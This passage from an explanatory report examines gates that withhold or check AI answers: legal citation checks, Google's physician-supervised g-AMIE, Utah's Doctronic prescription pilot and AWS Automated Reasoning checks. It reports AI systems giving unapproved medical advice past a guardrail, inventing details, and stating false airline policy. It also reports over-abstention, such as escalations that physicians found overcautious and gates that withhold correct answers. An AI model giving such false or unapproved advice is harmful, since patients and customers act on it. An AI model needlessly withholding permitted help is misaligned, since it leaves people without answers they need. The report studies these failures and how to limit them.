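The main drawback of a gate is over-abstention, because some real cases are missing from the databases. Liu and colleagues' test set included 129 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. An agent built on Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, flagged 65.9% of them as false. The GPT-5 agent flagged about 31, confirmed 24 from other sources and left 60 unresolved. A gate that released only the citations this agent confirmed would have withheld at least 91 of the 129.

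Unpublished decisions are especially hard to verify because many have only a Westlaw or Lexis number and free databases may not hold them. The gate should report such a citation as "not found" rather than "false" and pass it to someone with access to the paid service. The filer could also supply a copy. The law librarian Shay Elbaum proposes that courts require this for every unpublished case, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). But *Mata* showed that a copy from the filer does not prove a case exists, so someone would still have to confirm it with the court or a database.

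The third and fourth checks could also block legitimate arguments. Rule 11 allows lawyers to argue for extending or reversing existing law. A lawyer who wants to extend a decision has to cite it for something the court did not decide, and a lawyer who wants to revive an overruled decision has to cite it even though it was overruled. If the draft openly presents such a citation as an argument for change, the gate could send it to a lawyer for review instead of blocking it. The gate would still block "*Blackwell* requires this", but it would send "the court should extend *Blackwell* to this situation" for review.

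People without a lawyer have the most to lose from a strict gate. A lawyer can look for another case or open Westlaw, but a tenant writing her own defence may have no other source of help. Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. If the gate withholds her whole answer, she may file nothing or turn to a chatbot without one. A better design would release the parts that pass, with links to the opinions, and explain what it withheld and why. It could also refer her to the court's help for people who represent themselves.

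A gate would block fewer real cases if more court decisions were free to access. Canada has CanLII, a free database that is generally complete for decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". Yet Charlotin's database had 173 Canadian entries when The Straits Times reported on it, against 1,116 from the US, which has about eight times as many people. Many Canadians evidently don't run that search, but a gate inside the drafting tool would run it for them.

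## g-AMIE: a medical system that withholds advice until a physician approves it

A medical system can't check a diagnosis the way a citation gate looks up a cited case, because no database holds the correct diagnosis for a new patient. It can instead withhold every diagnosis until a physician approves it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a system at Google. The system, g-AMIE, is a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations.

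g-AMIE abstains from giving a patient individual advice however confident it is, so no answer threshold applies. The abstention is temporary, because the system drafts the advice and escalates the draft to a physician.

### Taking a history without giving advice

g-AMIE consists of several components built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of them interviews the patient by text in three phases. It starts with the main complaint, other symptoms and medical history, until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses. It then asks targeted questions to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally it summarizes what it has learned, asks the patient to correct the summary, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

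Vedadi and colleagues define individualized medical advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient or a recommendation for her care, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change in lifestyle. The interviewing component has instructions to give neither. But worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them, so a second component checks every reply before the patient sees it. Its prompt contains the definition and many examples, and the researchers tuned it on conversations that medical students had labelled. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long. A version that strictly blocked advice would also need a fixed reply to send when the third rewrite still contained some.

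In one consultation, the patient asked whether her symptoms could be something serious like cancer. g-AMIE acknowledged her worry and said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

After the interview, a third component drafts a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both drafts, which she sees beside the full transcript. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this review whenever she has time.

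### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomized study in which actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Only half of the scenarios involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician associates to handle by themselves. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two groups of 20 clinicians worked under the same restriction as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

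| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

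A language model graded the diagnoses against the scenarios' answers. g-AMIE also took a fuller history, covering 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Its plans were weaker than its diagnoses and included only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, though the clinicians' plans included even fewer.

These figures don't show that g-AMIE would outperform the same clinicians in a clinic. The clinicians had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice, and medical schools often teach physicians to form a diagnosis while they take the history.

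Reviewing a g-AMIE consultation took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a full consultation by text in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because it spans two studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

### How often advice slipped past the guardrail

The first two rows of the table differ on this question. In 6 of the 60 consultations, a rater thought g-AMIE might have given individual advice, but the rater was not sure in any of them. In a typical borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure readings would be helpful. The clinicians' breaches were sometimes clearer. Before the supervising physician had seen the plan, one physician told a patient that she would order blood tests and that adjusting the dose of an epilepsy drug was important.

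Only one person rated each consultation, and people disagree about what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80% of them.

The sample is also small. With no definite breach in 60 consultations, the true breach rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that held 10,000 interviews a month would give unapproved advice to nearly 500 patients a month.

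### What the physicians' edits changed

The supervising physicians made many edits. They believed there was a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed across all three groups. But independent raters judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They judged that edits to the early-career physicians' drafts improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios.

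Part of the difference may be regression to the mean, since a good draft has less room to improve. Edits did improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, and the reviewers consistently corrected details it had invented. But in 43% of g-AMIE's cases, the raters found that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. The reviewers had no training in the task and couldn't contact the patient to clear up doubts.

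The study therefore provides evidence that a physician can take responsibility for g-AMIE's drafts in less time than a consultation, but little evidence that the physician's review makes a good draft safer.

### Actors and text chat

The actors had scripts, and the scenarios even supplied measurements for them to report. Real patients forget their medicines, misunderstand questions and hide things that embarrass them. A text chat also omits signs that a clinician would notice in person, such as a patient struggling for breath, and rules out a physical examination.

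Actors played the patients, so the study could not test whether waiting for a reply harms real patients. It measured the quality of notes, messages and decisions, not whether anyone got better. Google's parent company funded the study. Vedadi and colleagues conclude that the system still needs clinical validation with its intended users.

### Utah's pilot with real patients

A pilot in Utah uses physician review with real patients, but for a narrower task. Since around the start of 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has been assessing requests to renew existing prescriptions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The pilot originally covered 192 drugs, including prednisone.

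Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription data network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. Physician review then decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
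| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In every phase, the system must also escalate complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

Some press reports gave stricter terms than the agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico story, describes a first batch of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. With nine classes, that would mean 2,250 checks before the system could act alone on all of them. The agreement requires checks for only 250 patients in total, or little more than one for each drug. Even if none of the 250 suffered a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%. Physicians might also have seen no requests for some of the riskier drugs.

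Before Phase 2 can begin, Doctronic has to reach the required number of patients and, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), demonstrate consistent safety in Phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months, so the system had not yet renewed a prescription by itself.

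### Results and objections

Utah has published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | about 66 | about 6 wanted more information |
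| Escalate (28) | about 19 | about 9 found it overcautious |

Coverage would therefore be 72%, and the system would abstain unnecessarily on about 9% of all requests. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and saw no urgent need to reduce it.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure is biased in the system's favor, because reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

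About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

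The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. This addressed the objection only for Phase 1, because by Phase 3 at least 90% of renewals would go out without a physician's review unless the system escalated them.

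By early November 2026 the state had kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The agreement's original 12-month term has probably ended, since the published copy has an electronic certificate dated 24 October 2025.

Utah has extended the approach to new prescriptions. Since October, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are sent. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. Because these drugs carry little risk, reviewing only the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance is easier to defend than for heart drugs or blood thinners.

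### Three ways to use a physician's time

An operator can have physicians review every draft, a random sample, or only the drafts that the model flags as doubtful. Suppose a system drafts advice for 1,000 patients, 50 of the drafts contain a harmful error, and a physician finds 80% of the errors in the drafts she reads.

| Design | Drafts read | Harmful errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft, before release | 1,000 | 10 |
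| A random 10%, after release | 100 | 50, of which she later finds 4 |
| The 20% that the model flags, if they contain 40 of the errors | 200 | 18 |
| The 20% that the model flags, if they contain 15 of the errors | 200 | 38 |

Reviewing everything gives the best protection but takes the most time. If each review takes 60% as long as a consultation, as with g-AMIE, 1,000 reviews take as long as 600 consultations. The 80% may also fall, because a physician who has approved hundreds of sound drafts in a row may start to skim, and automation bias makes her more likely to accept a wrong draft.

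Checking a sample of cases after release protects later patients but not those whose cases are checked. The sample is meant to estimate the error rate, but it does so poorly when errors are rare. If 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance.

Reviewing only flagged drafts fails when the model is confidently wrong. In one simulated consultation, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. When a system overlooks a symptom, it has no basis for flagging the case. The last row of the table assumes flags that identify errors about as poorly as GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence, which was at least 90% for 69% of its mistakes in the test described earlier. Such flags would catch only slightly more errors than picking 200 drafts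 at random, which would let 42 errors through.

Missing information can cause confident errors too. Doctronic's system can detect a conflict between a patient's answers and her prescription record, but not between her answers and a blood test it hasn't received. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider.

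Operators can combine the designs, as Utah plans to do in Phase 3, when physicians would review escalated cases and a monthly sample. The sample has to include drafts the model did not flag, because only those can reveal errors the model missed. For drugs with serious risks, an operator could keep reviewing every draft and use sampling only for other drugs.

### When waiting is dangerous

So far in this report, an abstention has scored zero, but in medicine it can do harm. Suppose a patient asks to renew apixaban, a blood thinner on the Doctronic list, and mentions a sudden, severe headache that began this morning. She could be bleeding into her brain. The system shouldn't renew the drug or diagnose her, but if it replies only that a physician will review her answers, the delay could kill her.

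g-AMIE's definition of advice creates the same difficulty. It includes referrals, so "go to the emergency department now" would count as advice that has to wait for a physician. The notes can also understate the urgency. In one real output from the study, the draft didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care, and adding a more urgent level of care was a common edit for all three groups. An edit of that kind comes too late if the physician opens the case the next morning.

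A system can withhold the diagnosis and still direct the patient to emergency care, because these are separate decisions with different penalties. Let r be the chance that the symptom is an emergency, c the cost of an unnecessary trip, and D the harm from delay when the emergency is real. Sending the patient is better when

r > c / (c + D).

If delaying emergency care is 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, the system should send patients to emergency care whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1%. Naming the cause would require far more certainty.

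This calls for an exception to the gate. Physicians could write a fixed message in advance, such as "This symptom may need emergency treatment. Call 911 now." A separate check would look for listed warning signs in every message from the patient. If it found a warning sign, it would stop the interview, show the message without waiting for approval and alert a physician. The Doctronic agreement provides for urgent cases to get a physician's immediate attention, but the patient with the headache should call an ambulance without waiting to hear from a physician.

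The check can only use symptoms that the patient mentions or the system asks about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of the listed warning signs. It would also raise many false alarms, since about 99 in 100 trips would be unnecessary for patients just above a 1% threshold. People who often get such warnings may begin to ignore them. For less certain cases, an operator could offer an immediate call with a nurse.

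Some live services shorten the wait instead. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the company Alan. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. This is safer for urgent cases but loses g-AMIE's main advantage, which is that the physician can review the case later.

Withholding a routine renewal can also do harm. Someone who has taken prednisone for years can become seriously ill if she stops suddenly. If an abstention costs D points instead of zero, the answer threshold becomes

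p > (L − D) / (1 + L).

With an error penalty of 9 and a D of 5, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 40%. To avoid so many wrong renewals, a service could arrange a few days' supply, where the law allows, while a physician reviews the case.

### What providers and states restrict

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This resembles g-AMIE's rule, but it governs what customers may do with the models and doesn't put a verification step between a model and a patient.

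In the US, states license the people who practise medicine. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's newsletter, notes that most state practice laws are written on the assumption that prescribers are licensed humans. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for its pilot of AI-based prescription renewals, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

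Other states have written rules for AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, so a message approved through a system like g-AMIE could go out without the label. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists there may use AI to draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve the plan.

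Utah grants its exceptions company by company. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists telehealth, pharmacy and medical practice laws among those the state has agreed not to enforce for the three health pilots it announced in October 2026. The Doctronic agreement also gives the company relief from specified state rules, but it preserves patients' right to sue. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Accountability is harder to settle for Nolla's prescriptions, because each one carries a clinician's name although no clinician wrote it.

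## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: blocking answers that conflict with written policy

A company's refund and leave rules are usually written down, so software can check an answer against them. It can't check a diagnosis this way. Companies have a legal reason to check answers, because courts have begun to hold them responsible for false answers from their AI systems.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36, but Air Canada refused a refund because its policy excluded requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay the C$650.88 difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

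Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote, and that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, and the exchange predated ChatGPT's release, so the reply may have come from a script rather than a language model.

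In May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the summaries had linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves, noting that only Google could compare its summaries with the websites behind them. German courts had long applied a weaker, indirect form of liability to conventional search engines, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*.

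The Munich decision is an interim injunction, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google planned to appeal. The decision also protects businesses that the summaries defamed, whereas Moffatt was a customer who had relied on an answer.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on AI models. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules.

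The company first uploads a policy document. Language models convert it into variables, such as the number of months an employee has worked, and logical rules that connect them. When a chatbot drafts an answer, several language models translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the user's case) and claims (what the answer asserts). An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, then tests each claim.

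The solver looks for a situation that fits the rules and the premises but makes the claim false. If there is none, the claim must be true. It also looks for a situation that makes the claim true, and if there is none, the claim contradicts the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the application can do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules | Release the answer and log the proof |
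| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Rewrite the answer or block it |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on missing facts | Ask for the facts or add the missing condition |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Check what the user wrote, then check the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagreed | Ask the user to clarify |
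| Too complex | The text or the rules exceed the system's capacity | Split the answer or simplify the policy |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable in the policy | Treat that text as unchecked |

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the service works only in "detect mode", returning its findings to the customer's application without blocking anything. The customer has to write the code that withholds an answer, so two companies with the same policy and the same findings could show their users different things.

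### A question about parental leave

AWS gives the example of a policy that makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave after they have worked for more than 12 months. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot drafts "Yes, you are eligible for parental leave."

The translation produces two premises, full-time = true and months worked = 18, and one claim, eligible = true. Since 18 is more than 12, she meets both conditions. The rule and the premises together imply that she is eligible, so the verdict is Valid and the application can release the answer.

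Now suppose she has worked there for only eight months and the chatbot still drafts "Yes". If the policy contains only this rule, the verdict is Satisfiable rather than Invalid, because the rule grants leave to people who meet the conditions but doesn't deny it to anyone else. An application that blocked only Invalid answers would let this one through. The company could add a rule that denies leave to anyone who doesn't meet the conditions, but releasing only Valid answers is safer.

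Translation can go wrong even when the rules are complete. If the employee writes "2 years" and the translation records 2 months instead of 24, the check will mark a correct "Yes" as Invalid. AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including its units and how people are likely to refer to it.

A Valid verdict also covers only the text that the models could translate. AWS gives the example of a student claiming he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the claim might be found Valid. The findings will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so the application has to check that list as well as the verdict.

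The solver is most useful when several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a park that gives older visitors a discount and sells credits towards admission at 60 cents per dollar. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 in the low season, and a chatbot tells her this is not enough to get in. Two Claude models judged that answer correct. The solver found that she could get in for $35.34, including tax, by buying 15 credits, even though using credits reduces her discount.

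### What "99% soundness" measures

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), whose preprint has the same title as An and colleagues' paper, report that AWS's method "exceeds 99% soundness". In An and colleagues' version, soundness is the share of all checked answers that the system did not wrongly approve. By that definition, a system that approved nothing would have 100% soundness, and a score above 99% does not mean that at least 99% of approved answers are right.

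They tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. In 1,131 of these the answer was right, and in the other 558 it was wrong or incomplete, or the question had no answer in the source. The system approved 169 right answers and 10 faulty ones, which gives

- soundness: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- share of approved answers that were right: 169/179 = 94.4%
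- share of right answers that it approved: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.

Selective risk was therefore 5.6%, and the system withheld about 85% of the right answers. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%. An and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that a company handling thousands of chats wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the definition rewards abstention, so they also report the approval rate for right answers.

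The table shows their results rescored with an error penalty L, in points per hundred answers, with withheld answers counted as abstentions. LINC is an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

| Method | Right answers approved | Faulty, as a share of approved answers | L = 1 | L = 9 | L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 33% | 33.9 | −230 | −561 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 7.3% | 33.9 | 10.7 | −18.3 |
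| AWS's checks | 14.9% | 5.6% | 9.4 | 4.7 | −1.2 |
| LINC | 6.6% | 1.3% | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Among the three gates, the language model does best up to a penalty of about 11 and LINC does best above that, so AWS's checks never come first. However, the comparison depends on only 10 wrong approvals by AWS's system and one by LINC, so a few different outcomes could change the order. LINC also failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases. The scores don't count the solver's explanations, which a developer can use to correct an answer.

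AWS's system approves so few answers partly because, by default, three language models have to agree on the translation. With a single translation, it approved 317 right answers and 27 faulty ones. Requiring agreement stopped 17 faulty answers and 148 right ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a faulty answer does more than about 8.7 times as much harm as withholding a right one.

### What human checking and rewriting add

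The benchmark used rules that no person had reviewed. An and colleagues also tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, before and after people spent several hours correcting the rules. On 62 test answers, the share of correct answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only 18 of the test answers should have failed, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%. People had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules.

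An application can send the solver's explanation back to the chatbot and ask for a better answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the chatbot could add a condition it had left out.

Rewriting also gives a bad answer more chances to pass, as rewording a question does. Human annotators had marked 14 of the benchmark's questions as unanswerable from the source text. After up to ten rewrites, AWS's system had approved an answer to one of them. The comparison methods, which used language models as judges, approved answers to 9 to 14 of them.

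An and colleagues created most of the benchmark's faulty answers by removing conditions from correct answers, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. They acknowledge that a real chatbot may make different mistakes.

### What a gate blocks in 1,000 answers

A chatbot that answers questions about a company's policies should be right more often than the answers in this benchmark. Suppose it drafts 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A gate that blocks 95% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would, on average, block 47.5 wrong answers and 190 right ones, and release 2.5 wrong answers and 760 right ones. Selective risk would fall from 5% to about 0.3%, but 80% of the blocked answers would be right.

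The table compares this gate with two variations. The last column gives the error penalty above which each gate is better than releasing every answer, if a blocked answer scores zero.

| Gate and drafts | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Blocked answers that were right | Worthwhile if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example gate, 50 wrong drafts | 760 | 2.5 | 80% | 4 |
| Example gate, 10 wrong drafts | 792 | 0.5 | 95% | 21 |
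| AWS's benchmark rates, 50 wrong drafts | 142 | 0.9 | 94% | 16 |

A gate becomes harder to justify as the chatbot improves, because it has fewer wrong answers to stop but still blocks right ones. A company that upgrades its model should therefore measure the gate's performance again. In the last row, soundness as An and colleagues define it would be 99.9%, even though the gate withholds about 86% of all answers.

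If people handle the blocked questions, the gate costs less in lost answers but more in staff time.

### Setting the cut-off from past answers

Many answers can't be reduced to logical rules. For these, an operator can use a statistical gate that releases an answer only if its confidence score is above a cut-off. Conformal abstention is a way to choose that cut-off using past answers that people have marked right or wrong.

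Suppose there are n marked answers, and the operator wants no more than a share α of all queries to lead to a wrong released answer. The operator chooses the lowest cut-off at which the number of wrong answers released, k, satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With 999 marked answers and a limit of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine wrong ones. With 99 marked answers it can't let through any, and with fewer than 99 the system has to abstain on everything. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 marked answers.

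This bounds the average error rate without assuming the confidence score is good. A poor score only lowers coverage. But the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all queries, like AWS's soundness, so selective risk can be much higher. The limit is also an average across kinds of question. If 95% of queries are routine and have an error rate of 0.5%, the other 5% could have an error rate of 10% and the overall rate would still be just under 1%.

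The guarantee holds only while new queries and answers resemble the marked ones. If the employer raises the waiting period for parental leave from 12 months to 24, the chatbot may keep giving the old answer with the same high confidence. That answer was marked correct but is now wrong, so the bound no longer applies. The employer can update a rule-based gate by changing 12 to 24 in the policy, but needs newly marked answers to update a statistical one.

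A related method splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those with low confidence, instead of withholding the whole answer. Its confidence cut-off limits how often any false claim remains. The user gets at least part of an answer, but the deletion can mislead. "You can take leave if you have worked here for more than 12 months" becomes wrong for many employees if the system deletes the condition. An and colleagues created some of their faulty test answers by deleting conditions in this way.

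### Combining a gate with an instruction to abstain

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a simpler gate, both alone and with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The gate gave each response three scores from 0 to 1: agreement between three attempts, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the words of the source text. It blocked the response if the average score was below 0.45.

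The test put 50 questions to three older OpenAI models, and only 10 of the questions had a clear answer in the text supplied. Without either safeguard, GPT-4o answered on 30% of the questions when it should have abstained. The gate alone reduced this to 18%, and the instruction alone reduced it to zero. Using both also gave zero, but GPT-4o then declined one of the 10 answerable questions. The instruction caused this mistake, since the gate alone released all 10 answers. The mistake remained in the combined system because it withheld a response if either safeguard was triggered.

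The gate performed worst when sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o chose one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the gate released 7 of the 10 responses. In these cases, agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and overlap at least 0.26. Even at those minimum values, the gate's score is 0.54, just under the limit. AWS's tool partly guards against this problem by checking for contradictory rules when a company creates a policy.

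Adding the gate to the instruction helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model, whose rate of unjustified answers fell from 6% to 4%. Hintsanen also tested 100 questions with no source text, where any answer counted as an error. The instruction alone made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain on 62 of them, while the gate blocked all 100. But without a source text the overlap score is always zero, so a response can pass only if the other two scores total at least 1.35 out of 2. The gate would therefore block many true answers too.

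### What the user sees and what the company records

When a check fails, the verdict often shows what is missing, so the chatbot can usually do better than a generic refusal. If the verdict is Satisfiable, the chatbot can ask how long the employee has worked there. If it is Translation ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify, as AWS recommends. If the answer is Invalid and can't be repaired, the chatbot should at least give the user the relevant policy passage and a way to reach a person.

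Timing matters too, because Moffatt booked a flight on the same day as the chat, for travel the next morning or later that day, and would not have flown at such short notice at full price. A useful message would have given the airline's number and said, "I can't confirm that you can claim this fare after you travel. Please call us before you book."

AWS also allows an application to release a Satisfiable answer with a warning that it may be incomplete. This hedges the answer rather than abstaining, so the employee with eight months' service could still act on it. For questions about money or legal rights, the application should withhold the answer until the missing fact is known.

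The application must also hold back the whole response until the check finishes, because users could otherwise read a false answer before it is blocked. The service can't check text while the chatbot is still writing it, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds. If the check itself fails or times out, the application should treat the answer as failed. Otherwise, an outage would let unchecked answers through without anyone noticing.

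For approved answers, AWS advises customers to log the rules that support the claim and a set of facts under which it is true. A company facing a complaint like Moffatt's would need more than that:

- the question, the draft and the text that the user finally saw
- the translation, how far the models agreed on it, and anything they left untranslated
- the verdict and the version of the policy in use at the time.

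The log should also include blocked drafts, because a company can measure over-abstention only by having people grade a sample of them. The log might help the company show that it took reasonable care, though neither the tribunal nor the Munich court considered a system like this. It will also contain personal details, such as a bereavement or a pregnancy, so the company should limit who can read it.

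### When the policy is wrong

The solver proves that an answer follows from the rules, but it doesn't check whether the rules are right. Suppose the employer has raised the waiting period to 24 months but the gate still uses 12. An employee with 18 months' service will get a false "Yes", and the log will contain a mathematical proof that this answer follows from the old rule.

Vague wording causes a different problem. Ryanair's policy states that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this applied to people who had taken the delayed flight. Translating the policy into logic requires choosing one reading, and no solver can determine which one the airline meant. The policy also denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions later. The automatic translation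 didn't link those exceptions to the rule, so a correct answer about a passenger the airline had refused to let board received the verdict Impossible.

Researchers are developing ways to find such faults before anyone relies on the rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between translations as a sign that the original text has more than one plausible reading. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, the rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed. AWS's tool produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, so a human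 resources specialist can check the rule without reading formal logic.

All of these methods compare the rules with the document, so none of them will reveal that the document is out of date. Someone at the company has to be responsible for keeping it current and testing the gate after each change. Editing the rules isn't enough, because AWS lets customers attach a fixed, numbered version of a policy to the live system. If human resources corrected the waiting period only in the working draft, the chatbot would go on approving answers under the old rule until someone deployed the new version.

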